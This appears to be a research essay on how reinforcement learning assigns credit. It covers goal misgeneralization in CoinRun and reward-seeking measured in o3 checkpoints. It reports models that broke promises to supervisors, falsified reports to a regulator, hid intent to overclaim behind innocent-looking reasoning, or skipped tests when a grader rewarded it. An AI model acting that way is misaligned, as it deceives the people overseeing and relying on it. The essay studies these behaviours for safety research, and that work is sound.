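A test in *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* helps explain why such signals can go wrong. The researchers took 400 responses to mathematics problems and measured how the model's predictions changed when its prompt contained an evaluation of the response. The evaluation either praised the reasoning lavishly and called the answer correct, or condemned the reasoning and called the answer wrong.

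Among tokens whose probability shifted noticeably under both evaluations, between 91% and 96% shifted in the same direction. If the model had treated these evaluations as information about success, the two would have shifted every token in opposite directions. A step that raises the value from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the chance of failure from 0.5 to 0.2, so it should become more likely given success and less likely given failure. The shifts mostly reflected the presence of an evaluation in the prompt, not whether a token had helped.

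The largest shifts were on words that the model could easily replace, such as "But", "So", "Wait" and "Therefore". The shifts on digits and mathematical symbols were very small. A token that already has a 99% probability can't become much more likely under any prompt, and the digits in a calculation are often that predictable, so their small shifts don't prove that they mattered more.

The researchers then tried using these shifts to assign credit during training. They gave the model the correct answer, found the tokens whose probability changed most, and set the sign of those tokens' credit by the direction of the change instead of the verifier's judgment. Tokens that became more likely got positive credit even in wrong responses. The strictest version reversed the sign for only about 1.5% of tokens, yet every version collapsed within about 30 updates. Reward fell from roughly 0.8 to zero,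 and the model repeated words such as "the" and "but" until it reached the length limit.

Connecting words probably caused the collapse because the known answer raised their probability far more often than it lowered it. Under GRPO, the updates to these words from right and wrong responses would largely cancel, but here the words got positive credit in both. The experiment is direct evidence that dense credit can destroy readable reasoning if it measures the wrong thing.

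The researchers' own method keeps the verifier's sign and reduces the credit of the most sensitive tokens by up to 20% before rescaling. It raised Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy on a 2025 competition benchmark to 43.6%, compared with 36.7% for GRPO, with somewhat longer responses. But increasing the same tokens' credit by up to 20% also beat GRPO, by a smaller margin, so the benefit can't come only from moving credit away from unimportant words. Training collapsed again when the maximum reduction was 50% or 100%, perhaps because long reasoning depends on connecting words even when no single one determines the answer.

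### Readability and reward

Exact credit would not make these mistakes, but it does not reward readability itself. Suppose a model can write a step in plain English or in private shorthand, and succeeds 80% of the time after either. Exact credit is then the same for both. If the shorthand raises success to 82%, exact credit reinforces the shorthand, and so does uniform credit on average. Both methods reinforce plain English instead if it helps the model avoid mistakes.

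Text that doesn't affect the reward gets no credit under an exact scheme, even if a reader would find it valuable. For example, a model might write "this applicant is Canadian, so I will approve" after it has already decided to approve. A monitor could learn from that sentence exactly what rule the model follows, but the sentence wouldn't affect the reward. Exact credit would not itself remove the sentence, but it also wouldn't prevent updates to other tokens from changing it.

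Readability gets credit only when the reward depends on it, and the effect depends on what the reward measures. Yu and colleagues' sufficiency reward favors text from which another model can work out the answer, so precise credit should reinforce the sentences that make this possible. A penalty for admitting bad intentions can have the opposite effect. A commenter on *Vestigial reasoning in RL* trained a model to file reimbursement claims, rewarding it for getting more money and penalizing it for explicitly planning to lie. The model learned to overclaim consistently with innocent-looking reasoning. Exact credit would probably have taught it this sooner, because the penalty would fall on the sentence that stated the plan and the reward on the false claim.

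## An agent that ran to the end of the level instead of to the coin

A developer can find a habit such as overclaiming by looking for it during training, but a wrong goal may stay hidden until the situation changes. In goal misgeneralization, a system keeps its skills in new situations but uses them to pursue something that merely coincided with the intended goal in training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of it.

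### The coin by the wall

Their best-known example uses CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level and avoids enemies and obstacles. Its only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The agent trained for 200 million time steps on 100,000 different levels, so it had to learn general skills instead of memorizing a few routes. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

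An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it by accident. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The replication attributes the small difference to the trained agent's skill at staying alive, because the agent didn't seek out the coin and kept running after passing it.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels, the agents became much more likely to pursue it, and doing so in more levels helped further. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent that trained with coins only in the rightmost 20% of the level could later find them anywhere.

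Langosco and colleagues trained these agents using PPO with a value network and a $\lambda$ of 0.95. Each step therefore received its own credit rather than a uniform amount, but the agents still learned the wrong goal. The researchers didn't compare different kinds of credit, but a short calculation shows why even exact credit would not have helped.

### Two goals with the same advantages

Suppose one agent heads for the coin and another heads right. Both goals call for the same actions on the original training levels, so suppose the agents also choose every action with the same probability. At one pit, both jump 80% of the time and otherwise fall in. Every jump leads to the coin, which gives a reward of 10, so the value before the pit is 0.8 × 10 = 8, ignoring discounting. Exact credit is therefore 10 − 8 = +2 for jumping and 0 − 8 = −8 for falling in, whichever goal the agent has.

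If two policies act alike in every situation that training can reach, their values and advantages are also equal at every step. Better estimates only get closer to the same numbers for both policies.

Which goal the agent learns also depends on what its network responds to. In a very simple network, the log-odds of moving right instead of left might be

$$z = w_c\,c + w_r\,r$$

where $c$ is +1 if the coin is to the right and −1 if it is to the left, and $r$ is +1 because the end of the level is always to the right. When the agent moves right with probability $p$ and gets credit $A$, the two weights change by

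$$\Delta w_c \propto A(1-p)\,c \qquad\qquad \Delta w_r \propto A(1-p)\,r$$

On the original levels, $c$ and $r$ are both 1, so every update changes both weights equally. Exact credit, uniform credit and pure noise therefore all leave the difference between the weights unchanged. If the network responded twice as strongly to the end of the level, with $r = 2$, then $w_r$ would grow twice as fast as the other weight under any kind of credit.

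Now suppose the two weights are equal and the agent moves right 99.9% of the time on ordinary levels. On a level with the coin to the left, the weights cancel and the agent moves right half the time. If 2% of levels are like this, and the correct direction is always worth $G$ more than the other, the average pushes are

- on $w_r$: $G\,(0.98 \times 0.001 - 0.02 \times 0.25) \approx -0.004\,G$
- on $w_c$: $G\,(0.98 \times 0.001 + 0.02 \times 0.25) \approx +0.006\,G$

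The agent has almost nothing left to learn from the ordinary levels, so a few unusual ones can reverse the growth of $w_r$. It would learn much more slowly from the unusual levels if it also moved right 99.9% of the time on them, because it would rarely discover that left was better. More precise credit could speed up this learning, but the agent would still need to train on unusual levels.

### Which goal an agent picks up

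If credit doesn't determine which of two goals an agent learns, something else must. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied which goals agents learn by training 108 of them to reach objects of various shapes and colors in mazes, either in one stage or in two stages with different objects. They trained every agent with PPO, so the credit method never varied. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first.

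The agents' preferences were fairly consistent and depended more on shape than on color. In a different maze, Langosco and colleagues had found that color mattered more. Their agent was trained to reach a yellow line, and when given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time. Which feature an agent follows apparently depends on details of the network and the environment.

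Preferences from the first stage of training also persisted after the second, and when the old and new objects shared a feature, the agent learned little about the new object's other feature. The same would probably happen with exact credit. An agent that already goes to anything red will reach a red cross reliably, so its advantages will be close to zero and it will learn little about crosses. Brown and Young trained each agent only once, so some of the differences between individual agents may be due to chance.

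### Finding the levels that tell goals apart

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives a formal version of the argument. It calls a level "distinguishing" if an agent could pursue the wrong goal perfectly there and still do badly by the right one. On other levels, pursuing the wrong goal perfectly is always best for the right one too, so those levels give no training signal against the wrong goal. The paper also proves that a few distinguishing levels may not be enough. If training stops once reward is within 1% of the best possible, a policy that always pursues the wrong goal can still meet that threshold when at most 1% of levels are distinguishing.

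In one set of experiments, a simulated mouse looked for cheese in a maze. When the cheese was usually in one corner, the mouse learned to go to the corner unless about 10% of training levels put the cheese elsewhere. When the cheese was usually on a dish, separating the two in about 1% of levels was enough to keep the mouse from learning to go to the dish instead.

The researchers then tried choosing training levels by regret, which is the best possible reward on a level minus the reward the agent currently gets. Regret is high on a level where the mouse runs to an empty corner, so the program selects more levels of that kind. The most flexible version of this method, given the exact best possible reward, avoided the wrong goal even when only 1 in 100,000 of the original levels was distinguishing. When none of the original levels were distinguishing, it worked only if the program could create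 such levels by editing others.

This experiment also varied the accuracy of the regret estimate. In practice the best possible reward is unknown, so the program used the highest reward the agent had ever earned on the level. This estimate worked poorly in a game where the agent collects keys to open chests and only opening chests earns reward. The agent had learned to collect too many keys. On levels with many keys and few chests, it rarely did well even by chance, so the program underestimated its regret and selected too few of those levels. The flexible method then did worse than ordinary training. A better value estimate helped prevent a wrong goal here, but it did so by changing which levels the agent trained on, not how training credited its steps.

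### What the value network had learned

Langosco and colleagues tested the policy and the value network separately. They showed the value network 950 images from different parts of CoinRun levels, with and without a coin. Its estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. The network had learned to predict reward from the wall, or from something near it.

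When the researchers let the agent pass through the end wall, it kept going right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. The value estimate typically peaked just before the wall and fell afterward, so the policy had not simply learned to seek the places the agent's value network rated highest.

The value network's mistake does no harm while the coin is by the wall, because its predictions are right there. It could distort credit if training continued with the coin elsewhere. Suppose the agent runs past a coin in the middle of a level, the estimate rises steadily from 5 to 9 over the next 40 steps, and the level ends at the wall without reward. Ignoring discounting, the credit for the step past the coin depends on $\lambda$:

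| $\lambda$ | Credit for running past the coin |
|---:|---:|
| 0 | +0.1 |
| 0.95 | +0.6 |
| 1 | −5 |

With $\lambda = 1$, the missing reward counts in full and the agent learns that it made a mistake. With $\lambda = 0.95$, the drop in estimated value when no reward arrives comes 40 steps later and keeps only 13% of its weight. The rising value estimates outweigh it, so the agent gets precise-looking credit for moving toward the wall. New rewards would gradually correct the value network, but until then its errors would slow the agent's learning about the coin. This is an inference, because Langosco and colleagues did not continue training after moving the coin.

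Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, found a similar problem in a language model trained on mathematics. Developers often start the value network as a copy of a reward model, which has learned to score only finished responses and tends to give unfinished ones low scores. The value estimates therefore rose as a response got longer, whether or not the reasoning improved. If the estimate rises by 0.01 per token regardless of the reasoning, then with $\lambda = 0.95$ the rises add about 0.2 to the credit of each token far from the end, and much less to tokens near the end.

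The model's responses became much shorter and its accuracy fell, although the verifier was unlikely to reward short answers over long ones. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the extra credit given to early tokens. They first trained the value network on responses from a fixed policy, then used $\lambda = 1$ for the value network and a lower value for the policy. Together, these changes raised the score on a competition benchmark from 5.6 to 49.0. Although response length is a habit rather than a goal, this is fairly direct evidence that a value network's mistakes can change how a model writes.

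A value network can also influence which situations the policy encounters. Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun and 15 related games with separate networks for the policy and the values. The value network held more level-specific information, which can encourage memorization. Even without shared weights, it affected the policy through the advantages, apparently by steering the agent toward experiences that helped the value network learn. VinePPO avoids this influence because it has no value network, but its sampled continuations would still give the two CoinRun goals identical credit.

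### Less noise and accidental cues

*Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) provides the best evidence that precision can matter. In one environment, an agent starts near the left end of a corridor, has to fetch a key at that end, and gets a reward of 1 for opening the door at the right end. The door gives no reward without the key, and every step subtracts 0.01 from the reward. Once the agent has learned the task, it always has the key when it reaches the door, so it can ignore whether it has the key and act on its position alone. This fails if the experimenter starts it by the door without the key.

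Suau trained agents with two kinds of credit that have the same average update. One was the raw value of each action, and the other was the advantage, which subtracts the value of the agent's position. For a policy that picks the best action 90% of the time, moving right at the door gets:

| Situation at the door | Raw value | Advantage |
|---|---:|---:|
| With the key | 1 | +0.006 |
| Without the key | 0 | −0.994 |

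At that stage the agent almost always has the key, so most batches contain no examples without it. Training on raw values keeps strengthening the move to the right, regardless of the key, and never directly discourages it when the key is missing. Training on advantages barely reinforces moving right with the key and strongly penalizes the rare mistake of moving right without it.

Agents trained with either kind of credit did well in the original environments, but only those trained with advantages did well in the changed ones. The result held in three small environments, with ten runs of each method. Larger batches partly closed the gap in two of them, as expected if sampling noise caused it. In the corridor, normalizing the advantages within each batch, as most PPO programs do, removed the benefit.

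This is direct evidence that less noisy credit can change which cue a policy relies on. It is weaker evidence about token-level credit in language models, because GRPO already subtracts the average reward for each prompt, and Suau draws no conclusions about more complex environments. The finding is also compatible with the CoinRun result. A randomly moving agent lacks the key in about 17% of its visits to the door, so early training includes situations that show why the key matters. Precise credit helped the agent retain what it learned from those situations, whereas the original CoinRun levels included none that showed why the coin matters.

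In *Semifactual Credit-Augmented Policy Optimization*, Pan, Fu and colleagues (2026) looked for accidental cues in language model prompts by changing the irrelevant parts. They paraphrased mathematics problems, added typing errors, wrapped the problems in unrelated stories or appended irrelevant facts, then measured how much the probability of each token in a fixed response changed. Their method slightly reduces the credit of tokens whose probabilities are less stable than average, and gives no bonus for stability. They used it for only the first fifth of training, then switched to ordinary GRPO.

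A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way on mathematics scored 42.45% on a graduate-level science test, compared with 36.26% for one trained with GRPO. It also did better on mathematics problems with added distractions. The altered prompts supply information that ordinary reward lacks, much as moving the coin does, so the gain isn't evidence for precision alone. The model also learned faster, and the comparison used final checkpoints, so faster learning may explain some of the gain. Pan and colleagues measured accuracy, which can't show whether the model's goals changed.

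### Motives that lead to the same actions

In CoinRun, a researcher can tell the goals apart by moving the coin. A test that separates a wish to help the user from a wish to appear helpful or to satisfy the grader is harder to find. Riché, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) argue in *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* that reward constrains a model's motives even less than its actions, because several actions may earn the same reward and many motives could produce each action. They use "motives" to mean high-level features of the character a model adopts, which persist across situations and influence what it does, rather than conscious desires.

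They see this as an opportunity as well as a danger, because if several motives earn the same reward, developers can encourage a good one without the model giving up any reward. A commenter on the essay objected that deceptive models also combine high reward with bad motives. The reply was that blocking high-reward actions creates pressure to get around the block, possibly by deception, while changing the motive behind an action need not create that pressure.

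Riché and colleagues suggest several ways to influence motives during training:

- using prompts that change how the model understands its own behavior, including inoculation prompts, which present an exploit as acceptable in training so that using it doesn't imply bad intentions
- discarding responses that show unwanted motives
- adjusting internal activity linked to the model's character
- giving the model a way to report tasks that reward bad behavior
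- making its helpful character more resistant to change before or during reinforcement learning

In terms of the two-weight network, all of these change which features are active when the network receives credit, and none depends on dividing the reward more precisely. For example, if an inoculation prompt partly causes an exploit, some of the update may strengthen a response to that prompt instead of a general tendency to cheat.

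The second suggestion is risky, because the training on honest answers described earlier still led to more hacking. Riché and colleagues acknowledge this risk and also note that a model might learn to describe its motives favorably while something else drives its behavior, and that its view of itself may have little effect on how it generalizes. They call the evidence suggestive, because no experiment has cleanly separated a change in motives from a change in actions.

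## Reward-seeking in large training runs

One model may report honestly because its developers want honesty, and another because it expects a grader to reward honesty. Their reports look the same as long as the grader does reward it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research, tells such models apart by changing what they believe about the grader. It measures reward-seeking by how much a model's behavior changes in response. Its definition covers both a model that values reward for its own sake and one that seeks reward to protect another goal, for example by avoiding modification.

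### Teaching two copies opposite beliefs

Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would be simpler, but it often makes models suspect a test. When the grader's preference in a prompt conflicted with the user's, OpenAI's gpt-5.5 treated the conflict as a test and wrote the code the user preferred. Another model followed the user's preference because it expected graders to reward that choice, so its reward-seeking looked like loyalty to the user.

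The researchers therefore used synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on invented articles, memos and textbooks that all treat some claim as true. One experiment concerned list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in the programming language Python:

1. A language model wrote about 4,600 documents set in a world where OpenAI's code grader gives higher scores to list comprehensions, and a similar number in which OpenAI's leadership prefers ordinary loops.
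2. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of the tested model on these documents, about 20 million tokens in total. They fine-tuned another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same programming tasks and counted how often each used comprehensions.

The documents describe what the grader and the leadership prefer, but not how AI models respond, so the tested model has no described behavior to imitate.

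If $G$ is the grader, $D$ is the opposing authority and $f$ is the behavior, the measure is

$$\text{gap} = \text{rate}_f(G \text{ wants } f,\ D \text{ does not}) - \text{rate}_f(D \text{ wants } f,\ G \text{ does not})$$

If the first copy used comprehensions in 70% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap would be 40 points in the grader's favor. A general tendency to use comprehensions would raise both rates, so it would mostly cancel out of the gap.

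The opposing authority is necessary because models infer one party's wishes from another's. In a preliminary test without an opposing authority, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required comprehensions. It concluded that the leadership must support the law, and wrote comprehensions.

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model: one to please users, one the grader and one the leadership. On short Python tasks, each version sided with the authority it had learned to please. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a blog post about the study, also describes two models that Redwood Research, another safety organization, had trained to hack rewards. The gap averaged 86 points in the hacking version of gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 in the original. A hacking version of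 Kimi K2.5 changed much less, which matched Redwood's view that this model had internalized hacking less deeply.

These checks show that the measure responds to differences between models. They show less about what a 33-point gap means by itself, because Højmark and colleagues can't rule out that some feature of the documents makes the grader more persuasive. Changes in the gap over a training run are easier to interpret, since the documents are made the same way for every checkpoint.

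### Broken promises in the o3 run

The researchers applied the method to several checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3. The run focused on capabilities and included no safety training, so the results don't directly describe the o3 that OpenAI released. Across 14 coding evaluations and three choices of programming style, the average gap in the grader's favor rose from early to late checkpoints. Gaps between other authorities, such as users and the leadership, changed comparatively little. So the model became more responsive to the grader in particular, though the strength of the trend varied between evaluations.

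Programming style has no moral importance, so the researchers also tested honesty. In one evaluation, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but it can't complete the task without it. In the documents given to one copy, the grader rewards finishing the task while the leadership wants honesty; the other copy's documents reverse these preferences. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise. The last column gives the gap in log-odds, the same scale as the logits in earlier examples, because gaps between percentages shrink near 0 and 100.

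| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on what it thought the grader wanted, and this was often explicit in its written reasoning. The pattern was similar in a second evaluation, where the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies reports to a regulator.

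After fine-tuning on either set of documents, the early checkpoint broke far fewer promises than before. The researchers suspect that training on so much text about honesty made the model more honest in general. The difference between the two copies is therefore more informative than either copy's rate of broken promises alone.

The gap could widen because the model recalls the documents more often, even if its preference for the grader stays the same. Suppose both checkpoints side with the grader whenever they recall the documents, but the early one recalls them in 20% of tasks and the late one in 80%. The gap would then be four times as large at the late checkpoint. The stable gaps between other authorities don't rule this out, because a model with no preference between users and the leadership would show little gap however well it recalled the documents. However, Højmark and colleagues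 found that recall stayed low in some environments. Even if only recall improved, the model would act on its preference for the grader more often, which would still be a problem for anyone relying on its honesty.

The study is direct evidence that reward-seeking, as measured here, can grow during reinforcement learning. It provides no evidence about the effect of precise token-level credit, because the researchers compared checkpoints from one run and did not vary how that run assigned credit.

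### No effect in Olmo 3

vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the experiment with Olmo 3 and did not replicate the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the kind of training that uses answer checkers and test suites.

This result counts against the idea that any training with a verifier makes a model a reward-seeker. It doesn't show why o3 was different, since the two models differ in size, data, tasks and amount of training. Olmo 3 may have thought about graders too rarely at the start, or its tasks may have given it little to gain from doing so. The model could also prefer the grader but not show it because it fails to recall the documents, so finding no gap is most convincing when the model demonstrably uses the new beliefs during the task.

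### Whether thinking about the grader pays

The effect of precise credit on reward-seeking should depend on whether thoughts about the grader help the model earn reward. In the worked example, such a thought led to an exploit and had a positive advantage, so exact credit reinforced it. If the thought has no effect on expected reward, its exact credit is zero.

The best available evidence that thoughts about the grader can help comes from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Højmark and colleagues report Anthropic's finding that the model's internal activity distinguished easier-to-hack environments from harder ones, and that this distinction grew during training. When Anthropic steered the model's activity away from its representation of the grader, its behavior changed and it earned less reward in training. Steering can also disturb other useful computation, so the drop in reward may overstate how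 much thinking about the grader helped. The result still suggests that the representation had helped the model earn reward, and training with either uniform or exact credit would tend to strengthen it.

Reasoning about the grader can also lower reward. In an example from Højmark and colleagues, a user asked a late o3 checkpoint for a random odd number, but a stray block of data described a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model answered 4. If the real verifier had checked for an odd number, this reasoning would have had a negative advantage, and exact credit would have discouraged it. Training reinforces beliefs about the grader to the extent that they are accurate enough to raise reward.

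A model can also exploit a verifier without any such belief. For example, it might learn to add a command that skips difficult tests because this worked before. Exact credit would also reinforce this habit, so a rise in exploits alone isn't evidence of reward-seeking. However, Højmark and colleagues expect models that find varied and sophisticated exploits to be more likely to seek reward broadly.

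### Credit for unwritten thoughts

Training assigns credit to tokens, but a model can represent the grader without writing about it. Højmark and colleagues report that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's text mentioned grading.

An unwritten thought gets no credit of its own, so training strengthens or weakens it through the tokens it influences. Suppose that a representation of the grader makes the model open a test file 60% of the time, and that the model succeeds 90% of the time after opening the file and 50% of the time otherwise. The value before the choice is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74, so the exact credit for opening the file is 0.90 − 0.74 = +0.16. That update strengthens whatever connections could have made the choice more likely, probably including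 those from the active representation.

The model's representation of the grader is also active on many tokens that don't affect the outcome, and under uniform credit the updates on those tokens add noise. Exact credit removes that noise, but it can't separate the representation of the grader from an ordinary interest in reading the tests if both lead the model to open the test file.

Results from two o3 checkpoints also suggest that a model's written reasoning is an incomplete guide to its reward-seeking. On a set of evaluations designed to reveal reward-seeking, one checkpoint reasoned explicitly about graders in 30% of its responses and the other in 32%. But in the promise test, the late checkpoint's behavior depended far more on its beliefs about the grader than the early one's did. The comparison is loose because these results come from different evaluations. If the pattern is general,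 a developer who used token-level credit to penalize sentences about grading could miss most of the change in behavior.

### Why varied tasks can favor one strategy

In the CoinRun experiments, more varied levels helped the agent learn the right goal because they broke the link between the coin and the end of the level. But more variety may make reward-seeking more likely. No choice of tasks can separate reward-seeking from high reward if the model correctly guesses what each grader rewards. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to explain how variety could have this effect.

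The model classifies each response as reward-seeking or not. If $p$ is the share of reward-seeking responses, $s$ is their average reward and $l$ is the average reward of the others, then

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p\,s + (1-p)\,l$$

The essay calls $l$ the local skill, because it stands for methods that may work only in one environment. Each of the three quantities has its own logit. Differentiating the expected reward gives the push on each:

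- on the habit of seeking reward, $p(1-p)(s-l)$
- on the skill used when seeking reward, $p\,s(1-s)$
- on the local skill, $(1-p)\,l(1-l)$

If reward-seeking is rare, nearly all the practice goes to local skill. As local skill improves, the difference $s-l$ shrinks, and so does the push toward reward-seeking. Reward-seeking therefore takes over only if it spreads before local skill catches up.

If a model trains in many environments, a habit of working out what the grader rewards can carry over to all of them, but a trick for one database may be useless elsewhere. With 70 environments, the habit can get 70 times as much reinforcement as it would from one, while a skill that is useful in only one environment gets no more than before.

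In the worked example, the model thinks about grading in 2% of responses, and succeeds 70% of the time when it does and 40% of the time when it doesn't. The calculation keeps the 70% fixed and assumes that the habit transfers perfectly, local skills don't transfer at all, and all the logits have the same learning rate. With one environment, the habit grows only from 2% to 2.03% before local skill raises the 40% success rate to 70%. With 70 environments, the habit passes 50%. A habit that starts at 0.2% needs roughly ten times as many environments to pass 50%.

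In the full toy model, the skill used when seeking reward also improves with practice, so an early lead can last. The essay's simulations show a similar trade-off between starting probability and variety. The boundary between runs that end in reward-seeking and runs that don't is nearly a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales. The pattern held in simulations with up to 10,000 environments of varying similarity.

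By the same reasoning, using a variety of environments can favor a shared strategy even without extra training. If a developer splits the same number of updates evenly among 70 environments instead of spending them all on one, each environment-specific skill gets only a seventieth of the practice, but every update can still strengthen the shared strategy.

The toy model has weaknesses as a forecast. It assumes that when an AI gets better at a task without thinking about reward, the improvement doesn't help it when it does think about reward. The toy model's author considers this unrealistic. A commenter pointed out that reasoning about reward has downsides, and that training should not favor it if it merely relies on local skills the AI needs anyway. The commenter also noted that arithmetic transfers widely without being reward-seeking. Varied training should therefore favor useful general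 skills too, and these could close the performance gap before reward-seeking spreads. An AI can also earn reward without representing it. In the extreme case, it could memorize a good action for every situation in training.

### Forecasting the spread of a trait

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that quantifies the training pressures that make traits more common. The researchers verified it across different reinforcement learning pipelines and models.

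Two other formulas for how traits change show where token-level credit matters. The covariance that Soubki and colleagues use for visible traits is one part of the Price equation. The full equation has a second term for internal traits, which can change even when the text stays the same:

$$\Delta T = \text{Cov}(\omega, s) + \mathbb{E}\big[\omega\,(s' - s)\big]$$

As before, $\omega$ is a response's new probability divided by its old one. The trait's strength is $s$ while the model writes a response, and $s'$ when the updated model processes the same text. Biologists call the two terms selection and transmission.

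Suppose a representation of the grader is active in 10% of responses, and an update makes those responses 20% more likely. Selection raises that share by 2 points, to 12%. If the representation is also active in the updated model on 1% of the texts where it was previously inactive, transmission adds about 0.9 points. A monitor that only read the text would miss the transmission.

Credit affects both the selection term and the transmission term, because it determines the update that changes the response probabilities and the model's internal activity. For a small step, exact and uniform credit have the same average effect on each term, but the effect varies less with exact credit. Reallocating credit among tokens can change the average effect, and could increase both terms together if it puts extra weight on tokens that a representation of the grader influences.

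The other formula predicts a trait's direction before training begins. Let $g_R$ be the gradient of expected reward and $g_z$ the gradient of the average of some measurable behavior $z$, such as the logarithm of response length. A small step of size $\eta$ along $g_R$ changes that average by about

$$\eta\; g_z \cdot g_R$$

*Steepest Paths First* (2026) used a relation of this kind to predict, from the model before reinforcement learning, whether responses would initially get longer or shorter. The predicted direction was right in all three settings tested. Precise credit would not change the prediction, because $g_R$ is already an average over every response the policy could write.

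A developer could try the same calculation with the share of responses that mention grading. It would not directly predict the results of the promise test, which depend on the difference in behavior between two copies of the model that have learned different beliefs. That difference can't be measured in a single response, so the forecast would have to rely on a substitute, such as explicit reasoning about the grader.

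### How precision could change the outcome

The argument about incidental habits applies only when thinking about the grader has no effect on reward. This might happen if the task states every requirement and the verifier checks exactly those. Exact credit would then keep the habit from drifting but would not remove it.

Sampling noise alone probably doesn't explain the o3 results. Random drift could widen the gap in one run, but it isn't biased toward the grader, and a single run isn't enough to determine how much chance contributed. The Claude Fable 5 result gives a more direct reason to expect consistent reinforcement, because suppressing the representation lowered reward. If thinking about the grader does raise reward, exact credit keeps reinforcing it as long as it has an advantage.

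Both kinds of credit give the same average gradient, so precision could change whether the model learns the shared habit or the local skills only if less noise let some parts of the model learn faster than others, as it can with Adam. In the example with 70 environments, the habit would need only about 35 if its learning speed alone doubled, and about 140 if only the local skills' speed doubled. Doubling both speeds would not change the outcome.

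It is unclear whether more precise credit would help a model learn reward-seeking or local skills more. Thoughts about the grader may be rare among thousands of other tokens, so exact credit could make them much easier to learn. But if the habit of thinking about the grader is shared across 70 environments, averaging over them already reduces the noise in its credit. Each local skill is learned from fewer responses and could gain more from precise credit. In that case, more precise credit would make reward-seeking less likely, even though it also reinforces useful thoughts about the grader. This inference comes from the toy model and would fail if several environments taught the same local skills.

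Better verifiers would address the problem more directly when reward-seeking leads to exploits. If thinking about the grader no longer raised the chance of reward, its advantage would fall to zero. But a correct guess about a sound verifier can still help a model, for instance by making it check an edge case the user forgot to mention. Exact credit would reinforce that guess too, and the resulting model might behave badly when it believed no one was grading it.

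### An experiment on credit and reward-seeking

No published study appears to have varied the precision of credit and then measured reward-seeking with contrastive beliefs. An experimenter could do this with an open-weight model, but because ordinary research runs are much smaller than the o3 run, they might first have to fine-tune the model to think about grading in a small share of its responses. *Physics of RL* suggests this step for testing the toy model, since a short run might otherwise never produce the strategy.

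Three groups of runs would then start from the same checkpoint. The first would use uniform credit. The second would use step credit, estimating the value of each step by sampling continuations and scoring them with the same verifier. The third would use uniform credit with enough extra responses to make its updates about as noisy as the second group's. If step credit and the extra responses had the same effect, lower noise would explain the difference from the first group, and the finer division of credit would have no additional effect.

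Each group should train with a flawed verifier that rewards guesses about its tests, and separately with a sound verifier on tasks that state every requirement. To check that the verifiers differ in this way, the experimenter could sample continuations from just before and just after thoughts about grading and compare their average rewards. With 256 continuations at each point, the estimated average advantage of 100 independent thoughts would typically be off by about 0.004.

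At several levels of training reward, the experimenter would fine-tune two copies of each model on opposite beliefs and measure the gap in how often they broke promises. The experimenter would also need to test whether the copies recalled the beliefs during the tasks. With the flawed verifier, if the gap still differed between credit methods at equal reward, the credit method would have changed more than the speed of learning. With the sound verifier, random drift should make the gap vary more across runs with uniform credit without changing its average.

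The experiment would need several random seeds. With 300 responses from each copy and promise-breaking rates near 50%, the gaps in two runs would have to differ by about 12 percentage points to be clearly distinguishable, given sampling error alone. Comparing uniform and step credit with five seeds and four checkpoints per run would take 80 fine-tuning runs for each verifier, or about 1.6 billion tokens if each run used as many documents as the o3 study. Repeating the comparison with one environment and with many would also test whether variety favors reward-seeking and whether precise credit changes how much variety is needed.
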